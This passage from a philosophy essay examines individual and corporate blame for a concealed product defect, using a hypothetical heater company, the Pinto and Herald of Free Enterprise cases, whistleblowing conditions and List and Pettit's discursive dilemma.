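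Pauer-Studer agrees with his verdict but not his reason, which depends on what Miriam could believe about herself without psychological strain. Some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain. Pauer-Studer proposes asking instead whether a person's description of her work is consistent with the rules and aims of the practice she has joined. By this test, the heater company's lawyer can say "I only settle claims" about most of her work, but not about the promises of silence, because their purpose is to stop people from learning about the fires.

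### "I was ordered to"

An order is a weaker excuse than a threat. Someone who receives an order still decides whether to obey, and may know that it is wrong. When an order does excuse someone, it is usually because they feared what would happen if they refused.

In their 2013 book on *complicity*, or contributing to somebody else's wrong, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, the teller contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame because he had no real choice. The summary also describes an engineer whose employer threatens to fire her unless she helps build an oppressive system. She is complicit too, but losing a job is less serious than being shot, so the threat should reduce her blame without removing it. How much it reduces her blame depends on what losing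 the job would mean for her and on how bad the system is.

### "Someone else would have done it"

People often seem to accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) ran three experiments about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. Participants held a craftsperson less responsible the easier it would have been to find a replacement. The ship always got built, so the experiments were about credit for a success, and they left aside the intentions on which moral blame depends. The paper also describes an experiment by Falk and Szech involving a harm. More people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. In the market, they could tell themselves that someone else would make the deal.

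People feel less responsible when someone could replace them, but this does not mean they are less responsible. Even if anyone in the heater company manager's post would have closed the file, as he claims, whoever closed it would have been to blame.

The excuse is better when a person stays in order to limit the harm, like a safety officer who signs off one doubtful product because his successor would sign off ten. Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, but say it is still an evil, even when done with good intentions.

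### Five people and one decision

Suppose the engineer's report had gone to a five-member safety committee, and all of them had read it. The company could sell the heater only if all five signed. They all signed, and the tenant died. Any one of them could have prevented the death by refusing to sign.

Each member's blame depends on what she knew, what she chose and how free she was to choose otherwise, so sharing the decision with four others does not cut it to a fifth. Zimmerman's boulder shows that blame has no fixed total to divide. Compensation can be divided because the loss is a fixed amount. If five people owe the tenant's family £500,000 between them, one who pays more leaves less for the others. If extra signatures did dilute blame, the company could protect its managers by enlarging the committee to fifty, which would reduce each member's share to 2 per cent.

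Other people can reduce a member's blame by changing her situation. If a colleague deliberately deletes lines from a report before she reads it, she deserves less blame because she has worse evidence. She would be equally blameworthy if a software fault had deleted them.

Now suppose the committee decides by majority and all five members vote to sell. No member alone could have stopped the sale, since a single vote against would have made it four to one. Each can truthfully say her vote changed nothing, but accepting that excuse would clear everybody, as with List's lopsided vote.

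Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility in 2004 that accounts for the members' point. A person's score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that person's vote decisive. When all five must sign, every signature is already decisive, so N is 0 and each member scores 1. When the majority rules and the vote is five to nothing, two others would have to switch, so N is 2 and each member scores 1/3. The scores don't add up to a fixed total here either, since the sum is 5 under the first rule and 5/3 under the second.

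This is a reasonable measure of how close each vote came to deciding the outcome, but a poor measure of blame. Had the vote been three to two, each of the three would have scored 1. If one of them had then persuaded the two dissenters to switch sides, all three scores would have dropped to 1/3, even though persuading more people to do wrong would not have made her less to blame.

The two committees still differ in what a member gives up by voting yes. If she has a veto, she gives up a sure way to save the tenant. Under majority rule, she gives up only the chance of persuading two colleagues. A member who wanted to vote no, but thought it useless and gave in to keep the peace, has a partial excuse. A member who voted yes to save £2 a heater doesn't, because she never considered whether a no vote would have worked.

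### Taking part and failing to object

Suppose instead that four members vote to sell the heater and the fifth votes against. She is not to blame for the decision. But the heater goes on sale, and she says nothing more, though she knows what the others know. It is unclear whether she has become part of the concealment or has only failed to stop it.

Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, even if their own part made no difference. His example is the bombing of Dresden, where all the bombers are implicated in the firestorm. The dissenting member voted against the plan, so she did not intend to take part in it. If she later approves the advertisements calling the heater safe, she does take part, despite her vote.

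Kutz's view can explain some cases that are difficult for anyone who thinks blame requires causing harm. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines hundreds of criminals who each send a small sum to a villain raising money for an assassination. She receives far more than she needs and never spends one donor's money, yet that donor still seems answerable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks Kutz is on the right track and explains the case through authorisation, arguing that a person who gets someone else to act on her behalf can be liable for what that person foreseeably does, whether or not she caused it. This fits a chief executive who tells his staff to "make the problem go away" and asks no more about it.

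On Kutz's view, it is hard to tell where participation stops. He counts an engineer as complicit in his company's sale of land mines because the engineer designs control modules that he has reason to believe go into the mines, and because he keeps working with the company. If staying at a company were enough alone, the heater company's payroll clerk would be complicit in the tenant's death as soon as she heard a rumour about the connector, which seems too harsh.

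Lepora and Goodin argue in *On complicity and compromise* (2017) that complicity requires a contribution that helps the wrong along, or at least could. They distinguish it from full cooperation, in which each person is fully responsible as a joint author of the wrong, and from involvement that has no causal effect, which may include some cases of deliberately overlooking what others do. But if criminals commit another crime because they know a witness won't report them, the witness's silence has contributed to it. Likewise, if the four members who voted to sell went ahead because they were sure the dissenter wouldn't tell the regulator, her silence helped make the sale possible.

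Lepora and Goodin also offer a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on how voluntarily she acted and how well she understood what she was contributing to and that it was wrong. B is how bad the wrong was, C is how much she contributed, and S is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Suppose B is 10. Someone who contributes moderately (C = 0.5), half understands what she is contributing to (R = 0.5) and doesn't share the purpose (S = 0) scores 2.5. If she contributes the same amount but fully understands (R = 1) and wants the fires kept secret (S = 3), she scores 8. The bank teller scores zero however much he contributes, because his R is zero.

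The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure these things precisely. But the formula shows why "I didn't want anyone to get hurt" is a weak excuse, since that excuse removes only the second half of the formula. The second half does not include C, so a person who shares the purpose but does nothing gets some blame, which is odd because by the same account she isn't complicit. Perhaps she deserves blame for her attitude, but that would not be blame for complicity.

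### When to go public

The dissenting member could go to the regulator or a newspaper. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed rules for this situation in 1981, in an article on the Pinto. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. Engineers and other employees of large companies may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
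3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if, in addition:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

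The last two conditions are hard to meet, so critics can fairly object that they require too little of employees. In a company where people avoid taking notes at safety meetings, the documents may not exist. Hardly anyone can have strong evidence of how a regulator will react before telling it. The third condition also takes time to meet, and customers go on using the product meanwhile. On a literal reading, an employee who never mentions the danger doesn't meet the second condition, so she has no duty to go public. The natural fix is to treat reporting inside the company as a separate duty that comes first and needs much less evidence.

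People who say that speaking up would have changed nothing are appealing to the fifth condition. This excuse deserves some weight if they tried to raise the problem. Often, though, it is a prediction by someone who wants it to be true. A member of the five-person committee who kept quiet cannot know what the other four would have done after hearing an objection.

The best defence of De George's conditions is the harm that whistleblowers can suffer. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that companies and governments demote, bully, fire and even imprison whistleblowers, and asks whether blowing the whistle might therefore be beyond the call of duty. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had tried to protect the Challenger astronauts, later spoke publicly about his company's part in the disaster. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study*, colleagues treated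 him as a traitor and the company eventually put him on permanent leave. The ethics board of NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, distinguishes apparent improprieties from a probable or imminent danger to the public, which triggers an engineer's paramount obligation. Even so, according to a ruling reproduced in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, an engineer who blows the whistle may well lose his job.

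If the harm employees would suffer for speaking up can cancel their duty to expose a defect, though, a company can free them from that duty by punishing whistleblowers more harshly. The company's managers would then be to blame for the silence as well as the defect, which makes this less paradoxical, but customers would still be worse off.

Michael Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, points out that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal, and he bases their duty on complicity instead of their ability to prevent harm. A stranger may refuse a large sacrifice to save somebody, but a person whose own work helps put others in danger has a stronger reason to accept one, since otherwise she goes on doing wrong. On this view, the engineer who wrote the heater's safety certificate owes more than one who tested a different product, even if they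 know the same facts and face the same risk of dismissal.

Davis's view is incomplete. An accountant who happens to find the test report has contributed nothing to the defect, but if she could prevent a death by making an anonymous call, she plainly ought to make it. Complicity and the ability to prevent harm can apply together as reasons to act, and a person who is complicit ought to accept a greater sacrifice.

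It would be better if fewer employees faced this choice. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) cites De George for the argument that companies should build structures that encourage ethical conduct instead of expecting engineers and managers to be moral heroes. It also reports the reply that individual accountability matters even more in large organisations, because people in them can so easily hide behind the group. Both can be true, since somebody has to build the structures and can be to blame for not doing so. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) allows for whistleblowing both as a last resort for individuals and as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself.

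### What different posts require

A person's job affects how much she is to blame for a hidden defect, because it determines what she can find out about the defect and what she can do about it. The moral duties below follow from this, regardless of any duties the law adds.

| Post | What the person is placed to find out | What the post calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why the part fails | Record results in plain words, tell a superior, go higher if nothing happens |
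| Safety manager | How tests, complaints and returns fit together | Look for patterns, and stop sales or demand a decision when people may get hurt |
| Lawyer | What happened to people who used the product | Ask the engineers why before closing a claim, and refuse to hide a continuing danger |
| Chief executive | Almost anything, by asking | Make sure bad news can travel upwards, and check a safety assurance before signing it |
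| Director | What managers report, unless the board asks for more | Question the managers, and give staff a way to reach the board without going through them |

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for more senior people, because they can order others to find out. Junior employees can more often say truthfully that they had no power. The safety manager has the fewest excuses, because noticing danger is the job. A lawyer has an unusual reason not to go public, because she owes her client confidentiality, but that duty doesn't stop her from asking an engineer a question or warning the client's own directors.

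Senior people can also be to blame for how the company works. Salviato (2024), in *Who is responsible for corporate wrongdoing?*, separates direct responsibility for a wrong from structural responsibility for creating or keeping the arrangements that led to it. A director who never hears about a defect may have no direct responsibility for hiding it. She could still deserve blame for doing nothing if she knew engineers were afraid to report problems.

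### Gioia and the heater company

When the burned Pinto shocked him, Gioia put the car up for review, whereas CarCo's chief executive chose to remain ignorant. Gioia deserves little blame for his first vote because he did not yet know of the crash tests. But having seen both the photographs and the wreck, he could have asked whether anyone had crash-tested the Pinto.

Gioia's second vote, with the crash data in hand, is harder to excuse. If other small cars were nearly as bad, that was a reason to worry about those cars too. His colleagues all voted the same way, so changing his vote alone would not have changed the result. But he writes that his job as coordinator carried influence far beyond its rank and that he made the initial recommendations on recalls.

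Gioia's theory of scripts explains why the moral question didn't occur to him. It reduces his blame, because he wasn't weighing lives against money and choosing the money, but it doesn't remove it, because Ford had given him the job of noticing dangerous cars. He thinks he met his legal and professional standards, but he is troubled by whether he did what was right by his own conscience. That seems about right. Some blame also belongs to whoever gave one young man about a hundred active recalls to watch over. Gioia suggests training people with cases that interrupt the routine and prompt them to stop and think, and his superiors could have arranged something similar.

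The heater company's manager has no good excuse, because he understood the danger when he closed the file. He is directly responsible for the concealment, and he also kept the lawyer and the chief executive from learning what they needed to know.

The engineer did what her job first required when she reported the test. She hasn't yet met De George's third condition, so his rules don't yet permit her to go to the newspapers, but she can write to the chief executive and then to the board. Writing to them would take an afternoon, and she might lose her job for it. If she never does, she deserves some blame, though far less than the manager. She deserves more if he was relying on her silence.

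If the two clues in the quarterly summary never made the chief executive suspicious, he was negligent rather than wilfully ignorant. The chief executive's letter to retailers is the more serious fault, by Owen's reasoning about false assurances.

The lawyer is the hardest to judge, because the story does not include what she was thinking in December, and her emails might look the same whether she was wilfully ignorant or careless. If the second fire made her suspect the heater, and she avoided the engineers because an answer would have complicated the settlement, she was wilfully ignorant and deserves nearly as much blame as if she had seen the tests. If she thought the two households were just unlucky and wanted to close their files, she was careless in a job where she should have known to ask.

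## Is any blame left over once each person has been judged?

The heater company's manager understood the danger and hid it, so at least one person there deserves blame serious enough to match the tenant's death. After some disasters, investigators find many small failures but nobody like him. Philosophers say there is a *responsibility gap* when the blame that individuals deserve seems too small for the wrong, or when nobody seems blameworthy. Collectivists say that the company deserves the missing blame. Individualists reply that no blame is missing, or that we haven't looked hard enough at the people involved.

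### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded the car deck, and the ship rolled onto its side within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people.

The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure the doors were shut, but he left the car deck thinking the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and under the company's system he assumed the ship was ready unless somebody told him otherwise.

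Barry Sheen, the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded that sloppiness had infected the company "from top to bottom". In 1983 another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open, also because a crewman had fallen asleep. Captains later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers on shore answered with jokes.

Pettit opens *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) with this case. The company seemed gravely at fault, but the courts found no individual whose fault was serious enough for a proportionate punishment, and a later prosecution failed.

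Sheen did blame individuals, though. He suspended the captain's and the chief officer's certificates, and he wrote that everyone in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents, shared the fault. There was plenty of blame for the sinking of the Herald, but no one seems to have deserved as much of it as we would expect for 193 deaths.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart applied the idea to engineering. On their account, the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. An individualist would accept that sometimes no member can reasonably be held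 responsible, but would say that in those cases nobody is responsible.

In *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, Miller (2021) invents a carmaker that shows how this happens. Three engineers review a cheaper ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, one thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is sure it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. A design executive relies on the report when she assures the board that the switch is safe. Policy requires the board to defer to her, and it approves the switch by nine votes to one. Later the board triples production because research predicts the car will be unusually popular. Employees' doubts about the switch never reach the directors, and six drivers die.

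Scattered knowledge and partial excuses both reduce individual blame in this example. The directors approved the larger production run without knowing that an engineer had objected. The engineer is partly excused because, although she knew enough to worry, company policy gave her no place to record her worry and a senior colleague had contradicted it. Scattered knowledge can leave nobody in a company to blame if no one could reasonably have put the facts together, whereas partial excuses usually leave several people who each deserve a little blame.

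Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, similarly distinguishes harms that nobody did anything blameworthy to bring about from harms for which the blame people deserve doesn't "add up" to an amount in proportion to the harm. But Zimmerman's boulder example gives us a reason not to add blame up. If blame has no fixed total, five people who each deserve a little are not equivalent to one person who deserves a lot, and we can't find a gap by subtracting their blame from the size of the disaster.

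Miller's definition does not require adding up each person's blame. On her account, there seems to be a deficit when we feel that someone is responsible to a certain degree but cannot find any individual who is responsible to that degree. We can set the degree by imagining that one person did everything the company's people did. Suppose a woman who makes heaters alone sees one catch fire in a test, pays two burned households to keep quiet, and assures shops that the heater is safe. She deserves severe blame. If a company's people do the same things between them and none of them deserves blame that severe, there appears to be a deficit.

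Individualists can object that the comparison is unfair. The woman deserves severe blame because she knew all the facts when she wrote to the shops. If nobody at the company knew them all, nobody there did what she did. Anyone who insists that the company did it is assuming that a company can know things its members don't.

### Pettit's argument for blaming the company too

Pettit argues that companies meet the three conditions for blame, and that blaming a company is not redundant even after we have blamed the people who acted for it. Those people may have excuses that the company lacks. They may be reasonably ignorant of the harm they are doing together. They may believe, correctly, that it would happen whatever they did. Or they may be under so much pressure from colleagues that they are not fully in control. In Pettit's view, none of this excuses the company, because the harm depended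 on its conduct and it had no colleagues pressuring it. Its voting rules may even commit it to a conclusion that most of its members reject.

Pettit also argues that if we never blamed companies, people could set one up to do something bad that benefits them all, while making sure each of them had an excuse. The heater company's owners could put the test laboratory in one subsidiary and the claims office in another, and forbid the two to share files. Each employee would follow rules that looked sensible, and the owners would collect the profits without ever seeing a report of a fire. Pettit thinks we can guard against this only by holding the company responsible as well as its members. List claims more cautiously that treating companies as responsible may avoid gaps in responsibility in some cases.

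The incentive argument appeals to the good effects of blaming companies, but undeserved blame can have good effects too. A teacher might keep better order by punishing the whole class whenever somebody throws a book, but that wouldn't show that every pupil deserved it.

The example of the scheming owners doesn't support Pettit's argument either. People who organise a company to escape blame deserve blame for doing so. These owners kept the two offices apart to keep everyone ignorant, including themselves, so their ignorance was wilful and they deserve about as much blame as if they had read the files.

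Pettit's argument works better when nobody planned the excuses. Companies divide up work because it is efficient. One that happens to keep its test results from its lawyers may earn more for a few years than a rival whose lawyers see them, since it spends nothing on recalls, and other companies may copy its structure without thinking about fires. Many people then benefit from an arrangement that keeps them ignorant, though none of them designed it to do so. Public blame would give the company's directors a reason to examine the arrangement, but it would not show that the company deserved the blame.

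### Hasnas: a gap that we should leave unfilled

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, John Hasnas accepts for the sake of argument that companies are fit to bear blame, but he argues that we should never blame them. He claims that blaming a company achieves nothing desirable that we could not achieve by other means, and that it is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

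Hasnas takes his way of arguing from the legal scholar Felix Cohen. *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas 2010) recounts how Cohen made fun of a New York court in 1935. To decide whether people could sue a company there if it had incorporated in another state, the court asked where the company *was*. Cohen thought it should have asked how hard it would be for injured people to sue far from home and for companies to defend themselves in many states. Hasnas believes philosophers make the same mistake when they list the features of a moral agent and then check whether companies have them. He would ask what happens if we blame companies.

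Hasnas has a good case that blaming the company isn't needed for practical purposes. A court can still make the company pay, a regulator can force a recall, and we can still blame the guilty people. A household choosing its next heater needs to know whether the company has changed, but it can distrust the company without blaming it, as it would distrust worn brakes. Hasnas's alternatives do, however, leave out condemnation of the company itself. Some of the families of those who died on the Herald may have wanted to hear that the company had wronged them, not only that it owed them money.

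His appeal to liberal values rests on the idea that people should suffer only for what they themselves did wrong. A company pays a fine with money that would otherwise go to its shareholders, or perhaps its staff, and most of them had nothing to do with the wrong. This is a particular problem for Pettit, who says that we need to blame the company most when its members individually deserve little blame. If we then punish the company, the loss falls on people who, by his own account, deserve little or none of it.

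In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander*, Hasnas (2012) concludes that blaming companies is ethically acceptable only if it does not authorise punishing them as collective entities, and that this makes the whole debate "virtually pointless". He may be right about punishment, but the company could still be to blame. A mother may deserve blame for a robbery even if sending her to prison would be unfair to her children. And since Hasnas assumes, with Pettit, that companies are fit to be blamed, his argument shows at most that we should leave the gap unfilled, not that it is an illusion. I doubt that the debate would then be pointless, because people care whether whoever wronged them admits it, even when nobody goes to prison or pays a fine.

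### Miller: more power, more care

Miller, unlike Hasnas, argues that in most cases there was never a gap. She holds that people are blameworthy when they contribute to harm without adequate care for others, and that adequate care takes more effort from people who pose more danger or can prevent more harm. For example, an unusually strong man has to be careful when he shakes hands. A dermatologist who notices a deadly growth on a fellow passenger's skin may have a duty to speak up, though someone without medical training would not.

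People who act through a company can do far more harm than they could alone. Suppose a car part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously. A driver who buys one can reasonably ignore the risk. If a carmaker fits a million of them, and they fail independently, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail. The manager who orders the million therefore has to look into a risk that the driver may ignore. She also has to allow for the fact that her colleagues may be missing facts too, because companies divide up work.

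Some members have a further duty, which Miller calls *caretaker responsibility*. She argues that a group, like a child or a dangerous dog, can't exercise enough moral care by itself. Parents have to teach their children to behave, owners have to restrain their dogs, and members with the knowledge and authority to shape a group's rules have to design them to catch moral problems. In her ignition example, she blames the senior engineer, who didn't rethink his view when others had serious doubts, and the colleagues who kept their doubts within official channels. She also blames whoever set up a safety review with three engineers, one report and no room for dissent, and probably those who knowingly kept it going.

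Miller also thinks blaming the company is unfair. A company can't feel moral pressure apart from its members, so blaming it can move people to act only if the blame passes to them, and some of them don't deserve it. Miller imagines an engineer, Heroic, who keeps raising her concerns about the switch until the first deaths, writes to directors whose post is screened without her knowledge, and is demoted for being disruptive. Miller thinks it would be unjust for Heroic to bear even a little of the company's blame. She argues that blame mild enough to give Heroic no grounds for complaint would be too mild to make anybody fix the company.

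Collectivists can answer this by blaming the company without blaming each member. The company's fault could give its directors a duty to put things right, even if the directors did nothing wrong themselves. Miller accepts something very similar when she says that new board members must vote to repair harm done before they joined. So the unfairness to Heroic, like Lewis's objection, is an objection to spreading blame among members, and a collectivist can agree with it.

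Her account of heightened care is more persuasive, but it could set the standard too high. After a disaster, we can always think of one more check that somebody could have made. If we keep raising the standard until somebody has failed it, we will always find someone to blame, but only by blaming people for not foreseeing what we now know. The standard has to be one a careful person could have met with the time and information available. Nobody in Gioia's job, for example, could have given every recall campaign the attention that the Pinto turned out to need.

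Miller claims only that her account covers most cases, and her own opening example may be an exception. A typing error in an order sends a dozen bombers out with three times the intended load. The officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill. Fog hides the town, the enemy has jammed the radios, and thousands of civilians die. Miller thinks the pilots may be blameless. If the people who designed the ordering system had also taken reasonable precautions, I think we should call the deaths a terrible accident and stop looking for a culprit. Many people would feel that someone must be to blame, but Collins cites experiments in which people were more likely to think an outcome was intentional if it was bad. This is a reason to distrust the feeling, though it may still be right in some cases.

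### Which groups could fill the gap?

Collins uses "gap" differently from Pettit. For her, a gap in blame arises when we feel that a *particular* group or person is to blame, and then find on reflection that this can't be right. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a huge area of floating plastic. The world's users of plastic caused it, but they have no way of deciding anything together, so we can't blame them as a group. The plastics lobby is a little more organised, since its members share a goal and respond to one another, but Collins thinks it probably can't be blameworthy either. A company can be blameworthy, because its procedures can produce a decision that belongs to the company and differs from what any member would have chosen.

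Even then, she sets conditions. One is that the company made the difference, which she illustrates with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. If the spill had depended on a single BP employee acting outside his role, BP as a whole would not be its cause in the relevant sense. If BP's oversight was so poor that some such disaster was more or less bound to happen, BP would be the cause. By this test the Herald disaster looks like the company's doing. A sleeping crewman had already left the doors open on another ferry in the same fleet, and the managers had not installed anything to warn the captain if it happened again. But an individualist can agree with all of that and still blame the managers. The test shows at what level to look for the cause, but we still have to decide who deserves blame.

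Collins also holds that a company can be morally responsible only if it can respond to moral reasons, which it can't do if its procedures give members no way to raise them. Awkwardly, a heater company whose forms had boxes for cost and delay but none for danger might then escape blame *because* it was so badly organised. The blame would have to fall on whoever designed the forms, where Miller would have put it from the start.

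### Taking the manager out of the story

The heater case as first described leaves no blame unaccounted for, since the manager knew what he was doing. But suppose there is no such manager. The company used to make toasters, and an old rule classes any failure after eight hours of continuous use as "outside normal use". The rule was sensible for toasters, which nobody runs overnight. The engineer enters the heater fire on the usual form, a clerk applies the rule, and the form goes into an archive. As before, the lawyer settles the two claims and the chief executive signs the letter to retailers.

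If the lawyer suspected the heater and avoided finding out, she was wilfully ignorant and deserves about as much blame as the woman in the workshop. In that case, little or no blame is left over. If she suspected nothing, she was careless. The engineer deserves some blame if she noticed that nobody had acted on her report and let it go.

The chief executive now looks worse than before. He took a toaster company into bedroom heaters, which people leave on while they sleep, without asking whether he would still hear bad news under the toaster rules. That is a serious failure of caretaker responsibility. Counting it makes the gap much smaller, and anyone who overlooked it would be too quick to blame the company.

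The woman in the workshop knew that her heater could kill people and hid the danger, while the chief executive was negligent about a danger he knew nothing about. Nobody at the company knowingly hid anything. An individualist will say that there was therefore no concealment, so no blame for concealment can be missing. A collectivist will say that the company told retailers the heater was safe when its own files held a report of one burning, and that nobody's negligence accounts for that. So if any blame is left over, it is for hiding the danger, since there is enough individual blame for failing to prevent it.

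We can reduce the individual blame further. Suppose the chief executive who launched the heater has died, and his successor arrived only a week before the fire. The directors had hired an outside expert to review the reporting system, and the expert had approved it. Now it is hard to find anyone who deserves more than slight blame, although the company sold the heater and had evidence in its files that it was unsafe. I think this is the best kind of case for collectivism, but it doesn't show that the company is to blame unless a company can know what its files contain.

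Real cases seldom look like this. The ferry captains asked for warning lights, and the GM employee in the stalled Impala wrote that she was thinking of a big recall. Usually somebody gave a warning and somebody else dismissed it, so Miller is right about most cases, even if she can't explain all of them.

### When the blame exists but nobody can prove it

"Nobody was to blame" often means only that nobody could show who was. To check, we can imagine a perfect record of what everyone at the company knew and thought. If that record would show that someone was to blame, we lacked only the evidence.

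At GM, a perfect record would settle whether DeGiorgio forgot that he had changed the switch or lied about it, which his emails can't do. Prosecutors charged no GM employee, but they have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so their decision is weak evidence that no one deserved blame. After the Herald sank, by contrast, Sheen established in detail who had slept, who had left the car deck and who had joked about the lights. A perfect record would add something about the managers' motives but probably wouldn't reveal a wrongdoer he had missed. If we still feel that some blame is missing there, we are unlikely to find it with better evidence.

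Sepinwall's idea that a company's name is a placeholder suits gaps in proof well, though in a case like GM's the placeholder may never be replaced. Orts draws a practical conclusion from the same difficulty. According to Tobey Scharding's review of *The Moral Responsibility of Firms* (2017), which Orts co-edited, Orts thinks blaming individuals may be ideal, but companies are so complicated that there is a case for holding the companies themselves responsible, "if only for pragmatic reasons".

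Pettit's warning about incentives is also much more convincing here. People rarely set up a company so that everyone in it is truly innocent, but they can easily keep few records. Lawyers can discourage note-taking, and managers can give bad news over the phone. The guilty then look just like the innocent, even if individualism is true. If the company has to pay whenever its records are missing, its managers gain less by not keeping them. Hasnas could accept such a rule, because it makes the company liable without implying that it is blameworthy.

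## Can a company be an agent in its own right?

Suppose the old toaster rule sends the engineer's report to the archive, and nobody at the heater company connects it with the fires. Anyone who blames the company for hiding the danger must think that the company knew about it, and so that a company can know things. On this view the company is a *corporate agent*, an organised group with goals, beliefs and decisions distinct from those of its members. Peter French argued in 1979 that companies are agents because of how their members make decisions. List and Pettit later reached a similar conclusion from a theory of what any agent is and a paradox about voting.

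### French's decision structure

According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on French's article, he distinguished finding out who did something from holding someone accountable for it. To be accountable, a party must have caused the event by an intentional act. So a company can be accountable only if some intentional acts are its own and not just those of an identifiable person or group inside it.

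French found such acts in a company's *internal decision structure*, which consists of a chart of posts, showing who answers to whom, and a set of rules by which people recognise a decision as the company's. Some of these rules are about procedure, such as a requirement that the board vote. Others are about policy, and require a decision to fit the company's settled aims.

He compared the structure to chess, with the chart as the list of pieces and the company's rules as the rules for moving them. Sliding a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only because the rules of chess exist. In the same way, three people who raise their hands in a room have launched a heater only because the chart makes them directors and the company's rules make their vote a decision.

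French then used the point that an event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. When Hamlet stabs the person hiding behind a curtain, who turns out to be Polonius, he intends to kill the person behind the curtain but does not intend to kill Polonius, although these are the same killing. Similarly, the heater company's directors may vote for the launch for private reasons, one to please the chairman and another to get home. Under the description that the decision structure supplies, the company launches a heater to raise its winter sales. French held that this is an intentional act of the company even if no director voted for that reason.

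The test gives an awkward result when people break the rules. If the heater company's policy was to cut costs and launch on time, the manager was acting for the company when he closed the file. But if a written rule required him to send every fire report to the board, the concealment seems to have been his alone. A company could then avoid blame by adopting a strict safety policy that everybody ignored.

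An early objection to French was that organization charts and rulebooks don't show how people in companies make decisions. A collectivist can answer by including the rules that people actually follow. For example, GM trained staff to avoid certain words when describing dangers, and that was company policy regardless of what was written in its safety handbook. This answer is sensible, but it means French no longer has the clear test he started with, because somebody now has to judge which habits belong to the company and which are only common among its staff.

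### A robot on a table

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit start with a much simpler agent than a company: a small imaginary robot that moves around a table top on wheels and scans for cylinders. When it finds one lying on its side, it sets the cylinder upright. If someone knocks over another, the robot rights that one too. It sometimes fails, for instance by pushing a cylinder off the table, but it succeeds reliably enough that we can predict its movements from its goal and the position of the cylinders.

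List and Pettit think this is enough to make the robot an agent. It has states that represent how things are, states that set how things should be, and a capacity to act to make the world match its goals. Their approach is a form of *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief, intention or feeling because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The robot is not responsible for anything, since it can't judge whether cylinders ought to be upright, and Pettit's three conditions for blame require more than agency. But if wires and wheels can make an agent, an organised group of people might make one too.

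A group has a problem that the robot lacks. Its view of the world has to come from its members, and they may disagree.

### The vote on the recall

Suppose three managers at the heater company must decide whether to recall the heater. They agree that a recall is right only if the danger is real, the proposed fix works and the company can afford it.

| Manager | Is the danger real? | Does the fix work? | Is the cost bearable? | Recall? |
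|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sales | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each manager's views are consistent. If they vote directly on the recall, they reject it unanimously. But then the company has no reason it could give a regulator, because most of the managers think the danger is real, most think the fix works and most think the cost is bearable. If they instead vote on these three premises and act on what follows, the company recalls the heater although all three managers oppose the recall.

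The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit applied it to a workplace where employees who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. He calls the pattern the *discursive dilemma*.

Voting on the conclusion gives the managers what they want, but it causes problems because companies make connected decisions over months. When the insurer asks in March, the managers might agree that the danger is real. In April they approve the new connector as a working fix for next year's model, and in May they approve a budget that would cover a recall. By June they have committed the company to every premise, and they can reject the recall only by going back on something the company has already told other people.

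In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no way of counting votes removes the problem if the rule must work for any consistent views the managers hold, give each manager equal weight, treat every question alike, and never produce a contradiction or leave a question open. The proof is short for three managers. Because the rule treats all managers and all questions the same way, its verdict can depend only on the number of yes votes. Accepting a claim must also mean rejecting its opposite, so the rule must give opposite verdicts on two yes votes and on one, and on three and on none. Only four rules meet these requirements, and each produces a contradiction for some set of views.

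| The rule accepts a claim with | Views that produce a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 yes votes | Those in the table above: all premises pass, but the recall fails |
| 0 or 1 | Those in the table above: all premises fail, but the recall passes |
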